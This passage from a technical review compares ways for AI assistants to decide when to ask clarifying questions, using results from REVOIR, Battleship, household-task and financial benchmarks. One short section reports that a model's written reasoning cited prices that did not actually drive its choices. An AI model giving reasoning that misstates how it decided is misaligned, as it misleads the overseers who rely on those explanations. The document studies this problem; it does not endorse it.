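Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on questions with several valid interpretations. For example, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" may refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. GPT-4o-mini played the user and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B when its answer ended the conversation. In *ReAct*, a common prompting method, the model writes a line of reasoning and then chooses to ask or answer.

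| Method | Questions | Correctness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | not reported |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 2,600 |
| Majority vote of 5 ReAct samples | 5.28 | 0.545 | 18,900 |
| Majority vote of 20 ReAct samples | 5.63 | 0.564 | 73,900 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | not reported |
| REVOIR with EIG as its goal, smallest budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | not reported |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 10,600 |
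| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 21,500 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.28 | 0.451 | not reported |

The *budget* is the number of words the user and assistant can exchange in each message without a penalty. *Tokens* are the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes, so their number roughly measures computation.

When the researchers gave the model the correct answer to put in its own words, it scored 0.619, so asking could add only about 0.124 to the score for answering at once. At its smallest budget, REVOIR achieved a third of that gain with two questions. ReAct achieved slightly more but needed nearly four.

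The comparison with the version that maximises expected information gain (EIG) is the cleanest test, because both versions use the same prompts to form beliefs and draft questions. With about two questions each, REVOIR scored 0.011 higher. This lead is small, especially given that the scoring model is imperfect and agreed with people in 41 of the 57 cases where they preferred one of two answers.

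Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR does best when the penalty per question exceeds 0.008 points of correctness. But above about 0.022, answering immediately beats every REVOIR setting in their table, because the penalty for two questions exceeds the 0.042 points they add. With an even smaller budget, REVOIR would ask less and might stay ahead at higher penalties.

The saving in questions was larger with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Maximising EIG or using an entropy threshold led to similar correctness but took 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. ReAct asked very few questions and gave worse answers.

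Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the model asked hardly any questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. They suspect that the model used the extra reasoning to try to write a better answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question. This matters for the case against explicit rules, because one might otherwise expect a model that reasons for longer to work out the value of asking a question without a separate calculation.

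With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered directly than with any method that asked questions. Its direct answers often covered several interpretations at once, for example by listing the actors who had played Santa in four different productions. The scoring didn't penalise length, so it ignored the extra reading. For a short factual question, a list like this may well be less trouble for the user than a clarifying question, but an assistant can't cover several interpretations when it has to take a single action, such as buying one ticket.

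### When the user can correct the answer

In a second version of the test, the simulated user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong. At its largest budget, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B asked 2.6 questions in this version, down from 5.6, and received 1.3 corrections. Its total interventions (questions plus corrections) fell from 5.6 to 3.9, with no loss of correctness. ReAct's total rose from 3.8 to 5.1, and the entropy threshold's rose from 3.9 to 11.9.

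REVOIR did not reduce the total number of questions and corrections at every setting. At its smallest budget, questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections brought the total to 2.2. These totals also count a correction the same as a question, although a user has to read a wrong answer before correcting it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that only REVOIR adapts sensibly to corrections, but they base this on a comparison that used one small model. In their tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, ReAct also almost stopped asking questions when corrections were expected. A model can apparently learn this adjustment without calculating anything, although REVOIR still gave the best answers among the methods that could ask questions.

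### Household tasks

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which an assistant prepares breakfast in a simulated home described in text. The benchmark has eight tasks and 16 invented users, whose hidden preferences include non-dairy milk and drinks before food. The assistant is scored on the share of relevant preferences it satisfies.

They also fine-tuned a policy called Reflection-DPO. A teacher model with access to the user's preferences proposes each action. The student model, without that access, generates a question that might have helped it predict that action. If the question makes the teacher's action sufficiently more probable, they train the student to ask it. Otherwise, they usually train the student to copy the action.

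Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on the same benchmark with Llama-3.1-70B and took the other results from Patel and colleagues. The table shows results for users who appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt's examples. Each range covers the results from two ways of updating the belief.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
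| STaR-GATE | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 33.0–36.4% | 2.0–2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 49.5–51.0% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 55.8–56.0% | 1.9–2.0 |
| Knows all preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The best version of REVOIR satisfied 13 percentage points more preferences than Reflection-DPO while asking about a fifth as many questions. For users whose own profiles were among the examples, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for Reflection-DPO on users from its training data.

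The difference in the number of questions is weak evidence about explicit rules in general, because Patel and colleagues trained Reflection-DPO to satisfy preferences, with no penalty for asking, so nothing in its training discouraged it from asking more than two questions. The difference in preferences satisfied is stronger evidence. REVOIR's prompt contained the full profiles of 12 users, but Reflection-DPO had trained on the same kind of information, and REVOIR satisfied more preferences even without any examples.

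Changing how REVOIR represented its belief made an even larger difference. With a belief over whole user profiles and no examples, it did no better than ReAct. Splitting the belief into 16 separate preferences added about 15 points, though the rule for deciding whether to ask was the same. Part of this gain may come from the prompt. The prompt for separate preferences lists categories to consider, such as cooking fat, toppings, drinks and dietary restrictions, and these closely match what the benchmark tests. The prompt for whole profiles has no such list. The version with separate preferences therefore had some knowledge of the task even without examples.

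Concern for the user's time also doesn't explain the low number of questions, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005. REVOIR therefore stopped when the expected gain from another answer fell below 0.05 percentage points. An assistant that knew every preference scored about 10 percentage points higher on preference satisfaction. REVOIR may have stopped too early, which can happen when a rule looks only one question ahead, or it may have failed to use the answers it received.

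The test could also have put REVOIR at a disadvantage, because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way. But the same Llama model played both the assistant and the user, which probably made the user's replies easier for REVOIR to predict and could have improved its result.

Neither study compares its rule with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the outcome minus a penalty for questions. STaR-GATE and Reflection-DPO both learn from selected examples instead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted Reflection-DPO to the ambiguous questions, where it scored 0.451, worse than answering immediately. They attribute this to a small training set and a training signal that poorly matched the quality of the final answer. Beating this policy is therefore weak evidence against learned policies in general.

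The comparison between AR-BED and BED-LLM comes closer because AR-BED was trained with reinforcement learning, but the comparison tested only what to ask, not whether to ask. CIGAsk was trained to decide when to ask, but on financial questions, for which neither REVOIR nor the method of Dong and colleagues has published results.

### Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studies a cooperative version of Battleship. A Captain tries to hit ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. Each turn, the Captain either shoots or asks a yes/no question, which is answered by a Spotter who can see the ships.

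The program represents the Captain's belief as a sample of boards that fit the shots and answers so far. A language model drafts questions and translates each into a short piece of code, which the program runs on every sampled board. The program picks the question with the highest EIG, allowing for occasional mistakes by the Spotter, and then estimates how much the answer would improve the next shot.

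Suppose the best shot now has a 40 per cent chance of hitting, and the answer would raise this to 60 per cent on average. The program multiplies the later chance by a discount, say 0.9, and asks because the result, 54 per cent, is higher than 40 per cent. The discount penalises asking. The program therefore uses EIG to choose the question, but considers only the next shot when deciding whether to ask it.

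Grand and colleagues also recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs. Pairs that asked more questions tended to hit ships more efficiently. Without the program, Llama 4 Scout won 8 per cent of its comparisons with these players and none of those with GPT-5. With the program, it won 82 per cent against people and 67 per cent against GPT-5, at about one hundredth of GPT-5's cost. In another game, *Guess Who?*, the program raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 28.

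The Battleship win rates reflect several improvements, because the program also chose where to shoot. The information gained from each question is more direct evidence of better questions. Nearly one in five of Llama 4 Scout's own questions, and about one in seven of GPT-4o's, could not have provided any information. The program almost eliminated such questions and raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits per question.

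This is strong evidence that a calculation can make a weak model ask good questions when the possibilities are known. In Battleship, the rules determine which boards are possible, and code can work out the correct answer to a question for each board. An assistant that books flights has to rely on a language model to come up with the possibilities and to work out the answer for each one.

### Counting the model calls

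The explicit calculation can also take little computation when ordinary code does most of it, as in Battleship. It takes far more when every probability comes from a language model. In the animal game of Dong and colleagues, the program considers five questions, three possible answers ("yes", "no" and "maybe") and 100 animals, which makes 5 × 3 × 100 = 1,500 combinations for a single decision. If each combination took a separate call to the model, a game with twelve questions and a final guess would need 19,500 calls.

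Dong and colleagues reduce the number of calls by having the model answer a question for all 100 animals in one call. Each decision takes one call to draft the questions, five to predict the answers, and 15 to estimate the belief after each answer to each question. That makes 21 calls per decision and 273 per game, compared with 13 per game for a model that simply asks and then guesses. Calculating the later beliefs with Bayes' rule would remove the 15 calls from each decision and reduce the total for the game to 78.

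REVOIR needs more calls on the household tasks because it also predicts the outcome of a whole plan. It compares three questions and simulates four users' replies to each, for a total of 12 replies. In the version that uses the most calls, each reply takes one call to simulate, 16 to update the separate preferences, and three to draft a plan, predict its result and judge it. The comparison therefore takes 12 × 20 = 240 calls. Another version updates all 16 preferences in one call and needs 12 × 5 = 60. It did about as well on new users.

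A developer can shorten the user's wait by running the 12 simulated conversations at the same time, since they don't depend on one another. The user then waits for about five calls in a row, plus the calls that prepare the belief and the questions. The total number of calls stays the same, so the computing bill does too.

The reported token count for REVOIR on ambiguous questions seems too low for the method as described. REVOIR considers five questions and five possible intents, which makes 25 simulated replies. If each reply took one call to simulate, five to update the belief, one to draft an answer and five to score it, a decision would take 300 calls. With about three decisions per conversation, the reported 10,600 tokens would leave about 12 tokens per call, far fewer than a single prompt contains. Either the program skips some of these steps or the reported figure leaves out some of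 the calls.

If the reported figures are correct, REVOIR at its smallest budget used about 8,000 more tokens than ReAct and asked the user 1.9 fewer questions, or 4,300 tokens per question avoided. If a million tokens cost one dollar, each avoided question would cost less than half a cent. If the true number of tokens were 25 times as high, it would cost about 14 cents. A person booking an expensive flight would probably accept either price, but 14 cents seems too much to pay to avoid a question about an old film.

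### The cost of training

A learned policy can make the same decision in one call, but a developer has to train it first. Published comparisons rarely report the computation used for training in a form that can be compared with the computation an explicit rule needs. For their fine-tuned policy on ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that they selected at most 2,669 training pairs from 17,090 records of the model's attempts, but not how much computation this took. AR-BED is an exception, but its reported training time leaves out the work of preparing GPT-5's probabilities.

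Suppose a developer trains a policy on 100,000 simulated conversations, each of which takes ten calls to a model. The conversations take a million calls in total, not counting the computation that adjusts the weights. If the trained policy saves 20 calls per decision compared with an explicit rule, it offsets those million calls after 50,000 decisions. A widely used assistant would reach that number quickly, but a small company's booking tool might never reach it, especially if the developer had to repeat the training whenever the task or the penalty for asking changed.

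## Transparency: what can be read, checked and set

An assistant can ask few, useful questions and still leave people unsure why it asked them. It may let a person read why it asked, check whether the reason was sound, or set how readily it asks, and it can offer one of these without the others. Suppose it is booking a ticket, asks "Morning or evening?" and adds that it asked because the ticket is non-refundable. The user can read that reason, but checking it would require finding out whether the assistant would have booked an exchangeable ticket without asking. To set how readily the assistant asks, the user would need a control, such as a setting for the minimum expected benefit that justifies a question.

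### The case for a written rule

The argument for the explicit rule assumes that a developer has written the rule down, that its inputs are numbers, that those numbers determine the decision, and that they describe the user. The last assumption requires the probabilities to reflect what this user may want, the utilities to reflect how much each outcome matters to them, and the penalty for asking to reflect how much a question bothers them. If all four assumptions are true, anyone who reads the log knows why the assistant asked and which number to change.

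Three of the premises are true by construction because a program does the arithmetic and can save every step. Dong and colleagues print such a record for one animal game and one diagnosis, with rewards of 1 and 10 and a penalty of 0.05 per question. Their table shows the model's stated confidence and the calculated value of information for some of the questions.

| Question | Animal: confidence | Animal: value | Diagnosis: confidence | Diagnosis: value |
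|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.26 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.22 | 30% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 41% | 0.20 | 60% | 2.15 |
| 8 | 55% | 0.05 | not shown | not shown |
| 9 | not shown | not shown | 90% | 0.70 |
| 13 | not shown | not shown | not shown | 0.04 |

A reader can follow both decisions without knowing anything about the model. Under the rule, questioning about the animal stopped when the value of another question had fallen to the penalty for asking it. Questioning about the diagnosis continued at 90 per cent confidence because another question was still worth 0.70.

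Such a record can also help a developer repair an assistant. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, give the example of a medical assistant that asks too few follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a heavy burden on the patient. The developer should correct the belief in the first case and reduce the weight it gives to that burden in the second, but can't tell from behaviour alone which change is needed.

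The premise that the numbers describe the user is much less secure, and the animal game gives a reason to doubt it. At 5 per cent confidence, an immediate guess is worth 0.05. After a question, each possible answer can contribute at most 0.05 to the expected reward, because no animal is more probable than that. The model predicts one of three answers ("yes", "no" or "maybe"), so the total is at most 0.15, and the question can add at most 0.10. The recorded value of the question is 0.26, so the confidence and the value can't come from the same belief. In the published prompts, the model states its confidence in reply to a separate prompt. A reader of the record can see that the two numbers conflict, but can't tell which, if either, is right.

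Some numbers look like probabilities only because a program has rescaled them. In the question-answering version of REVOIR, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a model score each possible intent from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program divides each score by the total. Scores of 10 and 8 become 56 and 44 per cent. But the paper also describes the scores as a stand-in for the logarithm of a probability, and converting them on that basis would give 88 and 12 per cent. If a wrong guess carries a penalty of 5, a true answer is worth 2.2 with the first pair of numbers and 0.6 with the second. If asking carries a penalty of 1, the assistant would ask under the first conversion but not under the second.

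### How far the probabilities depend on the wording

If a stated probability describes a belief, it should stay roughly the same when a developer asks for it in different words. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with three formats. The model gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, picks one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or chooses between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. The correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation), all below the 0.60 that the paper had set as the minimum for a stable belief.

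These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. The model stated a confidence of 90 or more in about 87 per cent of the numerical replies, and numbers that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. The model's choices to pass are stronger evidence of a problem. At 90 per cent confidence, answering is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, so the model should always have answered, but it passed in 26.8 per cent of these cases.

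Smaller changes of wording matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) compares asking a model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1 with asking it to accompany its answer with a confidence score on the same scale. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the two sets of numbers had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 on 100 queries. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tries seven versions of the request, with different scales, key words such as "certainty" and "probability", and verbal categories. Its stability score was 0.913 across these versions, compared with 0.986 when the request for confidence stayed the same and other wording changed. A developer who keeps one format can therefore expect fairly repeatable numbers, though they may still be wrong.

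A small shift in probability can reverse a close decision. With the non-refundable ticket, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than about 97 per cent confident, so it asks if one wording produces 95 per cent and books if another produces 98 per cent. A shift from 70 to 75 per cent would not change the decision. A developer could therefore log whether a second wording changes the decision, which is more useful to know than whether it changes the probability.

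### Whether the probabilities match the model's own choices

A model's stated probability may also leave out information that the model uses when it makes a choice. Yamin and colleagues tested this on four kinds of medical diagnosis. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate conversation about the same patient, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contained all the model's information about the diagnosis, then adding the model's choice would not improve a prediction of the true diagnosis based on that probability.

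The choice added information beyond the stated probability in all sixteen combinations of model and task. Knowing both reduced the prediction error by 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 to 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Of these smaller reductions, only that for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort is clearly above zero. Most of the models also became more inclined to diagnose a condition as the probability they stated for it rose, as they should.

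When the model itself makes the choice, this kind of gap shows that the probability doesn't fully explain it. Under an explicit rule, a program makes the choice from the probability, so the explanation is complete, but the program ignores any other information the model had. The log then accurately records how the decision was made, but using that information could have led to a better one.

Yamin and colleagues also withheld a fact about the patient and had the model give a probability assuming each value the fact could take. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each value is, should equal the probability the model gave without the fact. The value-of-information calculation relies on this equality. The models usually deviated from it by much more than a simple statistical model did, and models whose choices closely matched their stated probabilities were not reliably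 better at meeting it.

The newest models look better in this respect. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Each model responded to 16 different prompts about every case. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back. For the strongest models, this number ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 by chance. One stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

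The prompts described the same decision in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was above 33 per cent, or that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that would win two points or lose one. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the intended threshold with each description. Weaker models used different thresholds for the three, often requiring a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet. This supports having a program apply the rule instead of a weak model, since the program's threshold stays the same however the decision is described. The advantage may be small with a strong model.

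None of these experiments measured beliefs about what a user wants. A patient either has a disease or doesn't, but a user may not have settled on a preference until the assistant asks. The results for strong models are therefore encouraging but indirect evidence that the models' probabilities describe the user.

### The numbers somebody has to choose

Dong and colleagues call their method "parameter-free" because nobody has to search for a good threshold for each task. But they chose the rewards of 1 and 10, the penalty for each question, how many questions the model drafts and the most it may ask. Their prompts also affect the result. When the model predicts answers about animals, the prompt instructs it to prefer "maybe" to a guess, which changes how informative each question appears.

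The reward and the price matter most. Suppose a question would raise the chance of a right answer from 60 to 63 per cent.

| Reward for a right answer | Price of a question | Value of information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Act |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Act |

Multiplying the reward by ten without changing the penalty for asking reverses the decision about whether to ask, even though the user, the belief and the question are the same. Multiplying both by ten leaves the original decision unchanged, so only the ratio of penalty to reward matters. No fact about the model determines that ratio.

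The ratio also fixes a confidence threshold. If a question would settle the matter and a wrong guess is worth nothing, the assistant should ask whenever its confidence is below

1 − price ÷ reward

With a penalty of 0.05, this is 95 per cent for the animal and 99.5 per cent for the diagnosis. So the method replaces one chosen number with two others. This is still an improvement, because people can have an informed opinion about how much a right diagnosis matters compared with a minute of the patient's time, while few could say whether a model should stop asking at 90 or 95 per cent confidence. Unlike a fixed threshold, the rule also accounts for how much the available questions would reveal.

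Choosing these values was unusually easy in the experiments, because the rule used the same rewards and penalties that later determined its score. An assistant in real use has no predefined score to take them from. If a developer sets the penalty for asking a question at 0.05 and a user finds each question four times as annoying as that, the log will show a correct calculation that uses the wrong penalty for that user.

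The penalty for each question controls how many questions the rule asks. The table shows how many it asked as Dong and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.05.

| Task | GPT-4.1: price 0.01 | GPT-4.1: price 0.05 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: price 0.01 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: price 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 11.80 | 11.46 | 8.48 | 4.20 |
| Diagnosis | 8.07 | 7.99 | 7.63 | 6.99 |
| Flights | 1.49 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 1.07 |
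| Web shop | 2.95 | 1.74 | 2.15 | 1.20 |

Raising the penalty for asking reduced the number of questions in all eight comparisons. Apart from random variation in the model's replies, it could not have increased the number, because a larger penalty can't make the assistant ask a question it would otherwise skip. But a user couldn't predict the size of the effect. A penalty five times as high halved the number of questions about animals with Gemini and barely changed it with GPT-4.1. The reason for the small change could be harmless. If a model estimates the value of nearly every question at more than 0.05 until the answer is almost certain, it would stop asking at about the same point under both penalties.

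### Where the cost of asking could come from

A fixed penalty per question is simple, but it counts the tenth question as no more annoying than the first. Dong and colleagues note that their rule would work with any other penalty function, so this limitation comes more from the present data than from the method.

REVOIR's word budgets express the penalty for message length in a unit that users understand. A message of twice the permitted length incurs a penalty of 1, equal to the difference between a useless answer and a perfect one. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the budgets in six steps from 100 words read and 50 written to 400 and 200, the average number of questions rose at every step.

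However, the utility penalty for exceeding the word budget is steep. An assistant message four words over a 100-word budget loses 0.04, nearly as much as REVOIR's questions added to correctness at that setting, so in practice the budget is close to a hard limit on length. The budget also doesn't penalize interruptions, so a user who doesn't mind long messages but hates frequent ones can't express that preference.

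Research on interruptions offers a way to estimate how disruptive a question would be in a given situation. After proposing his principles for shared initiative in 1999, Horvitz worked with colleagues at Microsoft on making such estimates from signals such as a person's calendar and computer activity. An assistant with this estimate could hold a minor question until after a meeting. The estimate would not include the work of answering, which depends on the question. It would also rely on another model that somebody has to check, so it would fit the user better than a fixed value but be harder to read.

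Users' reactions could also help estimate the burden of a question. If a user skips a question that would have improved the outcome by 0.3, one could infer that the burden of answering was greater than 0.3. But the user may have been away, may not have known the answer, or may have misjudged how much depended on it. Answers are ambiguous too, because people may reply out of politeness or because the assistant won't continue until they do. The inference is sounder if users can easily decline, and Dong and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that they should always be able to. Time is easier to measure. The CollabLLM study timed its participants, but it compared whole assistants, so it can't isolate the time a single question takes.

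### A learned policy with a price setting

Nothing prevents a learned policy from having the same control. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the costs into the model's prompt as numbers and train it to respond to them. The assistant can ask a clarifying question, give one answer, or give several answers that cover different interpretations. Its reward is

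accuracy − price per question × number of questions − price per word × length of the answer

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. During training, the price per question is 0, 2 or 20 and the price per word is 0.1, 0.7 or 5. The assistant may ask at most one question.

For each request and pair of penalties, the program simulates many conversations between the assistant and a second model that plays the user. It finds the sequence of actions with the best average reward across all interpretations of the request, then fine-tunes the assistant on the best conversations that follow that sequence. It uses the average because a single conversation can score well when the assistant happens to guess the right interpretation.

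The table shows how often the trained model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, asked for clarification on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions. The two Gemini models received the same prices in their prompts but no training.

| Price per question | Trained policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

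The trained policy asked far fewer questions as the penalty for asking rose. At penalties it had not seen in training, it asked at rates between those for the neighbouring penalties it had seen. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the penalty rose, so a penalty stated in the prompt can't be relied on as a control until someone has tested it. Gemini 3 Flash did better, and more recent models may well follow such penalties without special training.

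Its adjustable decisions about when to ask also earned higher average rewards than always asking once or always answering directly. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, its reward was 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always answering. On AmbigQA, its reward was 6.6, compared with −9.6 for always asking and 1.3 for always answering. Training on direct answers alone raised that last figure to 3.6, so a little under half of the improvement over always answering on AmbigQA may come from better answers instead of better decisions about asking.

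The control is less dependable for a single request. Berant and colleagues identified the requests for which raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 should change whether the assistant asks. The policy made the right change for 45 per cent of them on AmbigQA and 62 per cent on the financial documents. About half of the changes it made were right. A user who raises the penalty can expect fewer questions over a week, but can't be sure the assistant will drop the least useful ones. An explicit rule drops the questions with the lowest calculated value, which helps to the extent that the calculation is right.

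A user of this policy can also change the stakes, although the reward has no separate term for them. Dividing the penalties per question and per word by ten has the same effect on the best decision as making accuracy ten times as important. Someone who needs the answer for a tax return could therefore lower the penalty per question from 20 to 2 and the penalty per word from 5 to 0.5.

Other learned policies have no such setting. The CIGAsk policy in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* receives only the conversation, and a bonus fixed during training determines how readily it asks. A developer would have to retrain the policy to change that, and training the larger model took about 22 hours on eight high-end processors. The difference comes from the training design, so being able to adjust an assistant's behaviour isn't a reason to prefer explicit rules in general. But neither policy outputs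 an expected benefit that a person could compare with the burden of asking.

### Reasons written in words

A learned policy could instead explain its question in words, since many models write out their reasoning before they act. But that reasoning may not reflect how the model decided. Berant and colleagues also tested an untrained Gemma 2 that had to write down, before choosing, which action would earn the highest reward given the prices. Its reasoning was supposed to refer to the prices, but it asked questions on the same share of requests whatever the prices were. Someone who read only the reasoning could easily conclude that the prices had influenced the decision.

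Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked the beliefs and preferred actions of agents as they reasoned their way through simple grid worlds described in text. The uncertainty an agent reported tended to fall as it approached a decision, but individual changes of belief did not consistently explain changes in its preferred action. However, when the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from another decision and made the agent act, it followed the inserted text. Written reasoning can therefore influence an action even when the beliefs in it are an unreliable guide to why the agent chose that action.

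The same model can also reason its way to different beliefs about the same case. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This affects explicit rules too if the model reasons before it states a probability. To reproduce a decision, a developer would have to save the reasoning along with the numbers.

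The most direct way to test a written reason is to change the fact it mentions. If the assistant says it asked because the ticket is non-refundable, a developer can repeat the request with a refundable ticket and see whether it still asks. This works for any assistant, even one that calculates nothing, but it takes many repeated requests to give convincing results, so a user booking one flight won't do it.

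## Robustness: wrong beliefs, unfamiliar users and new tasks

A complete log doesn't protect the user if the numbers in it are wrong. A learned policy has no written numbers, but with new users and tasks it still behaves in ways that suited the users and tasks it was trained on.

### When the true intent is not on the list

Suppose someone in Toronto asks an assistant for a flight to London on Friday and means London, Ontario. The assistant has five hypotheses about the departure time and price limit the user wants, and all five assume London, England. It calculates the value of asking "Which London?" by simulating the user's reply under each hypothesis. Every simulated reply is "England", so none would change the booking and the calculated value is zero, even though this is the one question the assistant needs to ask.

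Truthful answers can also make the assistant confident in the wrong intent. Suppose it considers only the morning flight (70 per cent) and the evening flight (30 per cent), with the non-refundable ticket from the earlier example, but the user wants a flight at midday. The assistant asks "Do you have to be there before noon?" and the user says no. If 5 per cent of morning users and 90 per cent of evening users would say no, the evening flight rises to 89 per cent. The assistant then asks "Would you rather avoid an early start?" and the user says yes, as would 10 per cent of morning users and 90 per cent of evening users, which raises the evening flight to 98.6 per cent. Another answer would be worth only 0.014 × 30 = 0.43, less than the cost of 1, so the assistant buys the evening ticket, which the user can't use.

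The method of Dong and colleagues uses a fixed list of intents, so it can't add one that is missing. In REVOIR, the model proposes five hypotheses again at every turn and may keep or drop the old ones. This can add a missing intent if the conversation contains a hint. The two answers about timing might lead the model to propose a midday flight, but the only clue to Ontario is where the Toronto user's request came from.

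### Too sure, or not sure enough

Overconfidence has the same effect even when the list is complete. If the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the morning flight when the real chance is 0.7, the calculated value of asking about the non-refundable ticket falls from 9 points to 0.6. This is less than the 1 point deducted for asking, so the assistant books without asking. At the real probability, that booking is worth 1 point on average and asking first is worth 9 after the deduction, so the wrong probability loses 8 points.

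The opposite error, underconfidence, does much less harm here. If the real chance is 0.98 and the model's estimate is 0.7, the assistant asks a question worth 0.6 at a cost of 1, for a net loss of 0.4. With the exchangeable ticket, neither error matters because the assistant books the likelier flight without asking either way. For high-stakes actions, a developer who can't calibrate a model well should therefore prefer an underconfident model to an overconfident one.

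Dong and colleagues checked calibration by comparing the model's probability for its top guess with how often that guess was right. The models were reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diagnoses, where calibration matters more because the reward is ten times as large. The check also doesn't test whether a model can predict how its belief would change after an answer, which the value-of-information calculation requires. A model can be calibrated about its top guess and still predict those changes badly.

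### Why the best estimate is usually too high

Random errors can make the explicit rule ask too much, even if they average out to zero for each question, because the program acts on the highest estimate. Suppose five candidate questions are all worthless, and the program's estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the five estimates will be about 0.58 on average.

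The table shows how often the program would ask a worthless question.

| Cost of asking | One candidate | Best of five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 34% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 58% |
| 1.00 | 2% | 11% |

The program also repeats the calculation after every reply. If each calculation has new errors and the cost is 0.50, the program would ask an average of about 1.4 worthless questions before acting.

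This bias might explain why Dong and colleagues' rule, which picks the best of five drafted questions, did worse than never asking when the penalty for asking was highest. Nobody has shown that it does, and a model that overreacts to answers would produce the same pattern. At least one result also suggests that the bias isn't always large. In the household tasks, REVOIR picked the best of three candidate questions with almost no penalty for asking, yet it stopped after about two questions. Large random errors would probably have kept it asking.

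A developer could test the explanation by re-estimating the winning question's value with new calls to the model and using only the new estimate. In the animal game, this would take four extra calls per decision. At a question cost of 0.50, the chance of asking a worthless question in the example would fall from 58 to 16 per cent. If the model makes the same mistake both times, the new estimate won't help.

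### What a learned policy keeps from its training

A policy trained with one simulated user may have adapted to how that simulator responds. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* tests this for CIGAsk by replacing GPT-4o as the simulated user with two smaller models. The table shows the results on financial questions.

| Simulated user | F1 | F1 when the policy asked | Asks on ambiguous requests | Asks on clear requests |
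|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 0.752 | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 0.536 | 46% | 13% |

The middle row is encouraging because CIGAsk evidently doesn't need one particular simulator. The smallest model often gave false replies when it played the user. For example, when the policy asked which period the user meant, the model replied "Fiscal Year 2019", although it was supposed to mean the first to second quarter. Asking less is sensible with such a user, but a policy that learns to do so will ask too rarely when people answer correctly. It is unclear from the published description whether the smaller models also played the user in the final test. If they did, some of the drop comes from false replies during the test rather than from what the policy learned.

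The more likely problem in practice is the reverse, where a policy trained with accurate users meets people who are vague or mistaken. The three simulators don't test this well, because they differ mainly in competence. GPT-4o is instructed to give only the detail the policy asked about, in under 20 words, and to push back if a question is vague. A real person might instead answer "Could you provide more context?" by naming the year.

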